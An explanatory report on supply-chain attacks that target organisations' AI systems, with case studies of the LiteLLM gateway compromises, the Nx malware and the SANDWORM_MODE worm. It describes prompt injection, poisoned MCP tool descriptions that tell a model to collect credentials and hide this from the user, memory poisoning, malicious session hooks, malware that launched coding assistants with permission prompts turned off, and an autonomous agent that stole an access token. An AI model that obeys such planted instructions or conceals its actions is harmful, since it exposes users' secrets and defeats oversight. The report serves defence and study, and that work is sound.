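# Supply-chain attacks that use AI systems for lasting access to organisations

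## How a company's AI system is put together and what it trusts

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a component or service that the victim gets from someone else, and the victim installs it or connects to it during ordinary work. Organisations that use AI systems depend on many suppliers. The language model usually comes from one firm and the software that routes requests to it from another, while the tools, the written instructions and much of the text the system reads come from people the organisation has never dealt with. Attackers have already got into organisations through several of these parts, and some kept access that no longer depended on the component they first corrupted.

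An AI system's "AI execution chain" is everything that shapes how it handles a request: training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), gateway, assistant program, configuration, tools, retrieved text, memory and credentials. Much of this chain is ordinary software and has the same kinds of weaknesses as other software.

### Packages, pipelines and access tokens

A dependency is software written by someone else that a program needs in order to run. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a programmer who asks for one package may receive a hundred. Packages come from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, where almost anyone can open an account and publish. An installer program looks up the package's name, downloads a compatible version and unpacks it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on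 AI supply chains, note that common installers also let a package run its own code during installation, before anyone uses it. A company can limit unexpected changes by pinning a dependency, fixing it to one exact version or to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does.

When a programmer finishes a change, an automated build-and-release pipeline usually handles the rest. A server fetches the dependencies, assembles the program, runs the tests and publishes the result. Nobody is there to type a password, so the server holds access tokens, which are long strings of characters that let whoever has them act as a user or service. The service that receives a token checks that it is valid but typically cannot check who sent it. Someone who copies the publishing token from a pipeline can therefore release a new version under the maker's name, and every customer whose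 installer fetches the newest version will get it.

### The AI parts

An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending mail. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and plans sequences of actions towards a goal. The model only produces text. An assistant program sends it the conversation and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. The program carries out the call, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool calls.

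An AI gateway is software that routes an organisation's requests to several AI providers and holds the keys for them. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, offers a single interface to more than 100 models, according to its *Getting Started* page. Employees get virtual keys with spending limits, and the providers' real keys stay on the gateway.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and functions. It may run on a supplier's machine or on the employee's own computer, where the assistant starts it.

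A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. LiteLLM publishes one that sets up its gateway. After the user types one short command, the agent asks which providers they want, installs the software, stores the configuration and keys on the machine, starts the gateway and sends a test message.

A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Programmers use hooks for chores like checking code style, or to block destructive commands. In the coding assistant Claude Code, command hooks can run without involving the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, warns that these hooks run with the user's full permissions and can change or delete any file the user can.

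### One request at an invented company

Marlow Freight, an invented shipping company, gives its programmers a coding assistant. Ines, one of the programmers, wants the assistant to find out why the nightly invoicing job fails and fix it.

Ines starts the assistant in the project's folder, her copy of the repository where Marlow keeps the code and its history. The folder contains a configuration file that a colleague wrote. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code such a file gives everyone who copies the repository the same permissions, hooks and plugins, though some of these settings take effect only after the user marks the folder as trusted. *Trusted Folders*, part of the guide to Google's assistant Gemini CLI, lists the restrictions that apply in that program until the user trusts the folder: it ignores the project's environment file, connects to no MCP servers and asks before every tool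 use. A single approval lifts all of these restrictions. Ines approves the folder, as she has for every other Marlow project, and so accepts the configuration file's contents without reading them.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's assistant, Codex. In both, once a repository was trusted, its code ran before the user had sent a prompt, with no reply from the model and no command to approve. Codex requires separate approval for each command hook, but the repository's tool settings produced the same result without a hook. According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't show the trust question in unattended sessions and treats the folder as trusted.

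Marlow's configuration file names two MCP servers, one for customer tickets and one for the invoice database. Each server sends the assistant a list of tools with a plain-English description of each. The program passes these descriptions to the model, which uses them to choose tools. The Model Context Protocol specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution and their descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this. A server may label a tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Marlow's assistant trusts both the descriptions and the labels.

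No one at Marlow compares today's tool descriptions with the ones the company approved last spring. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment. An attack that puts instructions to the agent in a tool's description or output is called tool poisoning.

The assistant now combines Ines's request, the tool descriptions and Marlow's standing instructions into one message and sends it, encrypted, to the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway decrypts the message and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections, the source code, the tool outputs, any credentials in the traffic and the model's replies are all in plain text, so whoever controls the gateway can read and change them. Ines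 cannot tell from her side whether a reply is the provider's own or a substitute.

Some operators exploit this position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, which are gateways that third parties run as a service. Nine inserted malicious tool calls into replies, and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. Marlow runs its own gateway, so it doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it still trusts the gateway's code and the code of every dependency.

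Marlow tried the model on typical tasks before adopting it and liked the results. A backdoor in a model is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Tests without the trigger show only the normal behaviour, so Marlow's trials could not rule out a backdoor. The company relies on the provider's reputation and on whatever checks the provider made of its training signals, which are the documents, example answers, human ratings and rewards that adjusted the model's weights.

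The first reply contains calls to read the error log, the project's notes and a customer's ticket about a missing invoice. The program fetches all three and adds them to the conversation. No step checks whether the ticket contains anything besides a complaint. The customer has never had an account at Marlow, but their words are now in the same text as the company's instructions.

Finally, the model proposes a command that installs a newer version of a package and reruns the job. In Claude Code's manual mode, Ines would have to approve it. In auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, Anthropic says a separate classifier model reviews actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. In either mode, an allowed command runs under Ines's account. In manual mode, the assistant's file tools need her permission to touch anything outside the project folder, but a command she has approved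 can write anywhere she can, unless the company confines commands in a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. The operating system checks whether Ines may run the command but has no record of whose text prompted it.

A conventional program's dependencies resolve to particular files before the program goes into use, so somebody can list and inspect them. Yang and colleagues contrast this with an agent, which assembles part of its supply chain while it works. Marlow's list of suppliers for this one request would have to include the customer who wrote the ticket, so nobody could have completed it before the ticket arrived.

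### Why text can act like code

Prompt injection occurs when an AI system follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

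Engineers have fixed this confusion in earlier systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who could whistle the right tones could operate the switch. The phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's text in a slot that the database never interprets as a command.

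A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text and computes what is likely to come next from all of it. David C argues that the model has no internal distinction between the two for a defence to enforce, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) supports his argument with a proof that perfect prevention is impossible where a model represents instructions and data in the same space and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not establish how rare successful injections can become, and it does not cover designs that enforce such a separation.

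Developers mark outside text with delimiters or labels and train models to give their users' instructions priority. These measures make a model less likely to obey instructions in outside text, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers them good engineering practice, not a hard security boundary. False data can also steer even an agent that obeys no outside instructions, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. For example, if the ticket names the wrong package for the invoicing job, the model may copy that name into its install command.

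David C prefers to compare a language model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act for them. He calls language models "inherently confusable". At Marlow, the deputy has Ines's permissions. A sentence in a customer's ticket can lead to a tool call, which the assistant program executes. The sentence then has the same effect as a command typed at Ines's keyboard.

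### Getting in, staying in and spreading

A foothold is an attacker's first working access inside an organisation. Persistence is the attacker's means of keeping access after a restart, an update or the removal of the original malicious component. Lateral movement is moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation, for example from an employee's laptop to the invoice database and then to the finance department's accounts.

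An injected instruction may last no longer than the conversation that contains it. Chu sorts attacks on agents by whether they last for a single call to the model, a session, many sessions, or as long as the weights stay in use. The short attacks matter here mainly because an agent can do something with lasting effects during them. If it adds a hook, saves a note to its memory or sends a credential to an outside address, the attacker no longer needs the conversation. Access can then persist in five places, and cleaning one does not clean the other four.

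Installed code is the most familiar means of lasting access. A malicious package may leave behind a second program, a scheduled job or a backdoor (a hidden way in). Marlow would have to remove the package and everything it wrote. It would then have to rebuild anything its pipeline had produced while the package was installed, starting from a known good version, because those products may contain the same code.

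Wiping Ines's laptop does not deal with stolen credentials, because the attacker has a copy outside the company. Marlow has to revoke each credential at the service that issued it, end the sessions the attacker opened with it and delete any further keys or accounts the attacker created. If a gateway was compromised, Marlow has to do the same for every provider key it held. The malicious code has to be removed before the replacement credentials arrive, or it can steal those too.

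Malicious configuration stays in place because it looks like part of the project. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious npm packages that installed session-start hooks in Claude Code. The hooks ran each time someone reopened an affected project. Uninstalling a package does not remove settings entries it wrote. Defenders have to delete them from every copy and branch of the repository and from the personal settings on each machine, along with any files the entries point to. Searching for suspicious settings helps, but Datadog Security Labs cautions that finding none proves little, because a project can start programs in many other ways.

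An attacker can stay connected through tools and their instructions, without a malicious program on the victim's machines. If an MCP server runs on the supplier's systems, Marlow has nothing to uninstall and has to disconnect the server and withdraw its permissions. To remove a skill or plugin, Marlow has to delete its instructions and scripts wherever employees installed them. Truong-Le and colleagues report that an attacker can spread a skill's malicious behaviour across auxiliary files, dependencies and remote services, so reading the main file may not show whether the skill is malicious.

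The last place is what the system has learned or stored. Many agents keep notes between sessions or look things up in a collection of documents, and a planted entry may sit unused until a later question retrieves it. In the literature that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 31 of 34 attacks on memory and document collections took effect only at retrieval. The attacker may not need access to the store. MINJA, an experimental attack, put malicious records into an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. Chu reports a 98.2% success rate for planting the records, and Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 76.8% for the whole attack. Recovery requires deleting the planted entries and anything the agent later derived from them, which depends on having a record of where each entry came from.

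A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to remove because it isn't held in any single line. The owner can return to an earlier clean version or retrain the model without the poisoned material. Further training on clean data is cheaper, but Truong-Le and colleagues discuss only one experiment that tried it, against a backdoor called BadAgent, and they rate the protection as limited.

Research has focused on keeping attackers out. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 are meant to prevent attacks, 14 repair a compromised system and two support recovery afterwards. These figures count published proposals, so they are weak evidence of what security teams do in practice, but a company cleaning up after an attack on its AI system will find few tested procedures to follow.

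### Implicit trust and zero trust

Implicit trust means accepting a component, message or request because of where it comes from, without checking it. Marlow's assistant does this whenever it acts on a reply only because the reply came from the gateway's address. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request, wherever it comes from, and grants it only the access it needs. Under zero trust, a command from Ines's laptop would face the same checks as one from outside the company.

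## LiteLLM: an AI gateway compromised twice in 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM under the project's own name on 24 March and 21 October 2026, exploiting the kind of trust that Marlow places in its gateway's code. Customers who installed these versions had done nothing unusual.

### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM's single interface follows OpenAI's format, so a program written for one provider can switch to another with few changes. Programmers can build LiteLLM into an application as a Python library, or run it as a server for the whole company. LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments that the security firm Wiz has data on, according to its *Three's a Crowd* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* lists NVIDIA, Netflix, AT&T and Okta among LiteLLM's users.

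An AI gateway has to hold working provider keys because it sends one with every request it forwards. A stolen provider key works from anywhere until someone revokes it at the provider. Researchers at Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), point out that an attacker who compromises LiteLLM can collect keys for several providers without breaking into any of them. The virtual keys that employees use are less of a worry because they work only at the gateway, and GitGuardian's *LiteLLM API Key* explains that an administrator who signs in with the master key can block or delete any of them.

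Six days before the first attack, LiteLLM (2026) reported a fault that could copy callers' authorisation headers, including API keys in plain text, into spending logs and traces. In April it disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks API keys, one of several vulnerabilities it fixed between the two attacks. An attacker who controls the release process does not need such flaws, because customers install the attacker's code themselves.

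Many copies of LiteLLM run on programmers' laptops and build servers and never act as a company's gateway. Those machines also hold valuable credentials, which the malicious code in both attacks collected.

### March: through a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Companies run it in their build pipelines, which also contain access tokens.

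SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence firm, traces the first theft to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a mistake in Trivy's automated workflows and took a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, without revoking all the old ones at once. Aqua later explained that an intruder with a still-valid token could have read the new secrets as Aqua added them.

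On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, the step that runs the scanner in a GitHub pipeline. A tag is a label that the project's owner can move to different code, so a pipeline that referenced an old version by its tag could receive the malicious one. Pinning the step to a cryptographic hash would have prevented this.

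The malicious release stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it. TeamPCP could then use a stolen publishing token to corrupt another tool and steal its users' credentials. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes this cycle as the group's core tactic. On 23 March the cycle reached tools made by Checkmarx, another security company.

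LiteLLM was compromised next. The usual account, given for instance by HackerNoon, is that LiteLLM's pipeline ran an unpinned version of Trivy, and the malicious scanner copied the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gives Trivy as the believed origin of the compromise.

Trivy remains the most likely source of the stolen credentials, but the machine they were taken from and the route the attackers used are unconfirmed. HackerNoon places the theft on a GitHub server, while BoostSecurity describes evidence linking the Trivy attack to LiteLLM's pipeline at CircleCI, a different build service. In the build logs that BoostSecurity sampled, LiteLLM's pipeline fetched the clean Trivy 0.69.3. Help Net Security mentions a maintainer's compromised account and malicious workflows that the attackers added.

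TeamPCP published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. The malicious code was not in the project's public GitHub repository, so a customer who reviewed the source there before installing would not have found it.

### What the March versions did

Version 1.82.7 ran its hidden code when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. In version 1.82.8, the attackers added a file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads certain files in that folder when it starts and can run commands in them. The malicious code therefore ran whenever anything on the machine started that copy of Python, even if the program never loaded LiteLLM and had nothing to do with AI.

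ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* summarises the analysis by Endor Labs, a software security firm. The malicious code first gathered credentials: keys for logging in to other machines, cloud access tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the files where programmers keep project passwords. It then encrypted them and sent them to a domain the attackers controlled.

The malicious code then tried to spread through Kubernetes, which runs programs in units called pods across a group of machines called nodes. An account with enough rights can create a privileged pod, which has nearly as much control over its node as the node's administrator. The code tried to create one on every node. If this worked, a single infected program could give the attackers control of the whole group, including machines that had never installed LiteLLM.

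The last stage installed a backdoor that ran as a background service and regularly checked for further programs to download. Removing LiteLLM did not remove this service, and the attackers still had the stolen credentials. Sonatype's researchers advised customers to remove the package, replace every credential it could have reached and look for anything else it had installed. They thought rebuilding the machine from a known clean state might be safest in many cases.

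A mistake in the attackers' code led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, noticed that his machine had run out of memory soon after Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malicious file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, until the machine stopped responding. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, which spread within the hour. Without this mistake, the code might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

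### How long the March versions were available

G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) gives an exposure window of around 40 minutes. HackerNoon's times are similar, with the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installations, at about 11:25. Snyk also counts from upload to quarantine but puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which makes the window three hours. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about five and a half hours because it counts until the malicious versions were removed at around 16:00.

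A company that searched its records only up to 11:25 could miss an infection if Snyk's time is right. LiteLLM gave customers scripts to look for build jobs that installed either version, with instructions to cover the whole of 24 March. That is sensible, since searching too widely takes only a little extra time.

Searching for LiteLLM by name could also miss infections. Corgea (2026) lists agent frameworks and MCP tools among the software that could install LiteLLM as a dependency, so a programmer might have installed the malicious version without having heard of the project. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were unaffected.

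### What the stolen files show

Assured (2026) reports that Wiz saw intruders test the stolen secrets and then use them to explore Amazon cloud accounts, abuse GitHub workflows and take more data. In some cases the exploration began within 24 hours. At least some organisations therefore suffered a second intrusion, although Assured does not say how many.

The larger numbers came out in August. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen credentials, analysed a 153 GB archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security firm, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. SOCRadar counts about 434,000 files from build pipelines. Corgea gives nearly the same number for the pipelines themselves,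 which would be a much bigger claim because one pipeline can produce many files.

None of these figures is a count of confirmed breaches. A company's domain may be in the archive because a file contained a working administrator key or just an employee's email address. Some of the keys will have expired before anyone tried them. To confirm a breach, a company would need evidence from its own systems that someone had used a stolen credential.

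The totals also do not separate the files TeamPCP took through Trivy from those it took through LiteLLM. Corgea attributes the whole set to the two LiteLLM versions, but the malicious Trivy release had been stealing the same kind of data from build pipelines since 19 March, five days before LiteLLM was compromised. Without a published breakdown of the files by date or source, it would be wrong to call all 2,500 organisations victims of the LiteLLM compromise, because some may never have installed LiteLLM.

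The Australian Federal Police estimate that the campaign as a whole affected more than 1,000 organisations and that the attackers stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data. They put the worldwide cleanup cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The arrests

On 26 August, police in Western Australia, working with the federal police and the FBI, arrested two men they allege belonged to TeamPCP. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), prosecutors charged a 21-year-old with eight offences, including unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime, and a 23-year-old with six computer offences. The police were still examining seized data and had not ruled out more arrests.

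Krebs calls TeamPCP's campaign the longest-running spree of software supply-chain attacks ever. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, thought the group was dangerous less for its technical skill than for how quickly it could use other people's published exploits and malware. He found no sign that TeamPCP had made the original Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025, but the group later copied it to make its own worms.

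An arrest doesn't cancel a stolen credential, and anyone with a copy of the archive can still try the ones in it.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

The second attack started with LiteLLM's own mistake. The company had built an experimental platform for running AI agents, and on 27 May someone added a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. The team noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. According to the project's analysis of 23 October, quoted by The Vanguard USA, "key revocation did not occur for the master key."

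The key kept working for more than four months. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent platform and found a much more powerful credential there, a GitHub access token that LiteLLM had given the platform's agents so they could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted what it could do. An agent that proposes changes needs only limited access to certain repositories, but this token gave the attacker owner-level access to all of them.

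The attacker then added workflows to LiteLLM's repositories that sent out the secrets they could access. These included similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed that the tokens had come from the logs of an internal gateway that was open to the internet. It had observed that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that a gateway might log, and it suspected that the intruder had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. Two days later, LiteLLM published the analysis that traces the attack to the master key and marked parts of its first report as inaccurate or incomplete. Articles from the first days, such as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, still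 give the earlier explanation.

Neither attack required deceiving a model, and people dispute whether such cases are more than ordinary security failures. In October, though, the AI system made a familiar mistake, leaking a key, more damaging. The key was for an experimental tool and would normally have exposed only that tool, but it exposed every repository the company had because LiteLLM had let its agents act under an owner's identity.

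### What the October version did

The malicious release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker tags that customers use to get the newest version pointed to the malicious build until 14:20. According to TecnoAndroid, security firms spotted the release within six minutes, but removing it from PyPI took more than an hour and a half.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the package. This is not a count of victims, because one company's build servers may download a package many times in an hour, and security firms download suspicious releases to study them. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week at the time, or roughly 230,000 in an average period as long as the one Wiz's figure covers, so most installations that day probably fetched an older version.

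As in March, the published package contained malicious code that was not in the source code on GitHub. Microsoft found that this code, too, ran whenever Python started. @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports an analysis by the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security, which counted 16 modules for collecting different kinds of secrets, including cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and keys for logging in to other machines.

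The October code targeted AI systems more than the March code had. It looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and queried the gateway's database for the stored provider keys and model settings. If Marlow's gateway had installed version 1.107.0, the attacker could have obtained the keys for all of Marlow's AI providers from one table.

A second program ran in the background and gave the attacker lasting access. Every hour it checked a file on GitHub for the address of a server, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. The attacker could edit the file to direct all the infected machines to a new server with new code.

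About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on someone else's cloud account at the owner's expense. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, the attacker was unidentified and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release. GMO Flatt Security treated the incident as separate from the one in March.

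### Why the new safeguards did not stop it

After the March attack, LiteLLM paused releases, built a new pipeline and resumed with version 1.83.0. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) set out plans for isolated build environments and short-lived credentials. The company hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and began paying outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. By October, according to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM signed its images and did not allow changes to existing image tags. It published through a private repository, and only an account tied to one office laptop could release a new version.

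One of the changes, the use of PyPI's Trusted Publishing, dealt directly with the March theft. Trusted Publishing accepts uploads from a pipeline that the project has named in advance. The pipeline authenticates with a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent publishing token to steal. The attacker in October didn't need one, because the malicious version was published by the named pipeline itself and PyPI accepted it as an authorised upload.

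Signing failed in much the same way. A valid signature shows that an image came from whoever controls the signing process and that nobody has altered it since. Here the attacker controlled that process, so a customer who checked the signature on the malicious image would have found it valid and might have trusted the image more.

The office laptop requirement was the safeguard most likely to have stopped the attack, since an attacker with stolen tokens would still not have the laptop. LiteLLM had relaxed the requirement earlier the same week so that two engineers could send bug fixes to customers every day. The new rule let any two engineers start and approve a release between them. GitHub could check only that the start and the approval came from different accounts, so one intruder using two accounts was able to do both.

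The several security controls that the attacker overcame were much less independent than LiteLLM's first report suggested. The attacker used the owner's token to get the engineers' tokens, then used those to satisfy the approval rule. According to IT-Administrator, the attacker also used the owner's token to turn off the protection against overwriting the release workflow.

The ban on changing existing tags protected customers who had pinned an earlier version, but customers who asked for the newest image got the malicious one. LiteLLM found all its earlier versions safe.

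The altered workflow took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, and that name was visible in the image's build records. The real repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. A provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how software was built, would let a customer's installer automatically reject software whose recorded source differs from the expected one. The attestation helps only if customers check the source as well as the signature. LiteLLM had listed build provenance among its plans after March.

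### Recovery and later changes

Cleaning an infected machine was awkward because starting Python, even to remove the package with pip, also started the malicious code. LiteLLM told customers to delete the malicious files without using Python, stop the background program and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. Customers then had to replace every password and key that the machine could reach. A machine with none of the known files could still be infected.

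The company began revoking every token connected with its internal systems and suppliers. This ended the kind of access that had survived since May, when the company dealt with the published file but not the key inside it. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, and a week later it published a post explaining why the measures taken after March had failed and what it would change. In November it announced changes to how often it releases new versions and a trial of long-term support versions. The security firm Trail of Bits also reviewed the software.

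Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key. Its pipeline instead obtains a short-lived certificate that names the workflow it is running. Under the instructions for a 4 December release, reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), customers check that the certificate names LiteLLM's release workflow on its main branch. An intruder can no longer copy a signing key and use it elsewhere, but one who can rewrite that workflow on the main branch, as the October attacker could, would still get a valid certificate. Keeping the approval rule strict and protecting the owners' tokens therefore matter more than the change in signing.

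A simpler defence for customers was to install only releases that were at least a few days old. This would have kept out the malicious versions, which PyPI withdrew within hours both times. GMO Flatt Security says that its service, which holds back new PyPI packages for three days, kept its customers safe in October. Waiting relies on somebody else finding the problem first, and it delays urgent security fixes. LiteLLM argues that such delays have become riskier because attackers can use AI agents to study a published fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before it makes them public.

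## Malware that hides in the settings of coding assistants

The malicious versions of LiteLLM ran whenever Python started. Other attackers have made their code run when a coding assistant starts by writing it into the assistant's settings, which few programmers read.

### What a settings file can run

Besides the shared settings in a project's repository, Claude Code reads personal ones from the user's home folder, which apply to every project on that machine. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) lists other programs whose configuration files can contain commands, including Gemini CLI, Cursor, Microsoft's editor VS Code and three package managers. VS Code, for example, can run a task whenever someone opens a folder.

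Suppose Ines installs a malicious package while working on Marlow's invoicing project. The package's installation script adds a session-start hook to the project's settings and saves a small program next to them. The next time Ines starts the assistant in the project, the assistant reads the settings and runs the hook's command under her account. The model isn't involved, so it can't refuse. If the change reaches the shared repository, Ines's colleagues get the hook with their next update.

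Ines may then learn that the package is malicious and uninstall it. Uninstalling clears only the folder where the JavaScript package manager keeps packages. The security firm Armor points out that the settings files are elsewhere in the project, so they stay, and anyone who later opens the repository can run the malware again.

Malware can also register an MCP server in the settings. The entry contains a command to start the server, and the assistant runs this command when it loads its tools, much as it would run a hook. The attacker can also use the server for tool poisoning, which works only if the model follows the instructions hidden in the tool descriptions. Better training might make a model refuse those instructions, but it wouldn't stop a hook, which runs regardless of what the model decides.

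### Nx: malware that gave orders to the victim's own assistants

Nx is a set of build tools for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions on npm, which stayed available for four hours. In *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner (2025) traces the break-in to an automated check on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The check copied each pull request's title into a command without making it safe, so any commands in the title would run too. The attackers used this to start Nx's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent them the project's npm publishing token.

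The malicious packages collected access tokens and other secrets as soon as someone installed them. They then looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the machine. They started any they found, turning off the permission prompts, and asked for a list of files likely to contain something valuable. The malware uploaded what it gathered to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined data from over a thousand victims to see how well the AI search had worked. About half had at least one of the three assistants. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because it was restricted to the current workspace by default. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers rewrote their prompt twice during the attack. One version presented the search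 as an authorised penetration test and led to refusals.

The assistants helped steal data in less than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique working secrets in the 20,000 files that the malware uploaded, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the attack as a whole. Most of the damage therefore came from ordinary code that read secrets from known places.

The figures show that models on real victims' machines carried out a thief's request. But the malware submitted that request where the user's own would go, so the assistants received no outside text that they might have treated as untrusted. The figures are therefore not evidence that hidden instructions in a tool description work.

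The malware used the assistants as search tools. It kept access through stolen credentials, so it did not need the assistants' settings for that. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub access tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing them. Intruders used leaked tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. The share of leaked tokens that still worked fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked them in bulk.

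### SANDWORM_MODE: a tool server that asked for secrets

In February 2026 the security firm Socket found 19 malicious npm packages with names similar to those of popular packages. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* calls the malware a worm, meaning that it spreads itself, in this case by using the victim's credentials to add its code to other packages and repositories.

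A programmer who loaded one of these packages usually got the function they expected. In the background, the malware collected publishing credentials and cryptocurrency keys and immediately sent out the keys. It then waited between 48 and 96 hours, depending on the machine, before unpacking its second stage. On build servers, which may exist for only a few minutes, it unpacked the second stage without waiting.

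The malware's second stage wrote an MCP server into a hidden folder in the user's home directory. It registered the server with Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, an assistant that runs inside VS Code, using entries that looked like ones a user might have added. The server offered three tools with dull names. Each tool's description contained instructions for the model to read login keys and cloud credentials first, pass them to the tool and leave this out of its replies to the user. The server saved whatever it received for the malware to send out later.

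The malware could also persist without an AI model. Git, the program that tracks changes to code, can run scripts called hooks when a programmer saves or uploads a change. SANDWORM_MODE added hooks to existing repositories and to the template that Git copies into new ones, so projects started later on an infected computer would be infected too. One hook put a malicious package back on a project's dependency list, and another sent out credentials each time the programmer uploaded code.

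Socket thought this was a pre-release build. The malware could switch to a test registry, its code for erasing the home directory was disabled, and a feature that would use a local AI model to rewrite the worm was incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that all the packages have been removed from the npm registry. GitHub and Cloudflare also took down the attacker's infrastructure. According to SC Media, Socket could not tell whether the author belonged to the group behind an earlier worm, Shai-Hulud, or had copied its methods.

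Neither Socket nor CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026), a later analysis of the same malware, identifies a victim whose assistant followed the instructions in the tool descriptions. The server is evidence that an attacker tried to steer models through tool text on programmers' machines, but not that the attempt succeeded. Even a successful attempt would have added little on machines where the malware's second stage had run, because the malware was already searching them for many of the same credentials.

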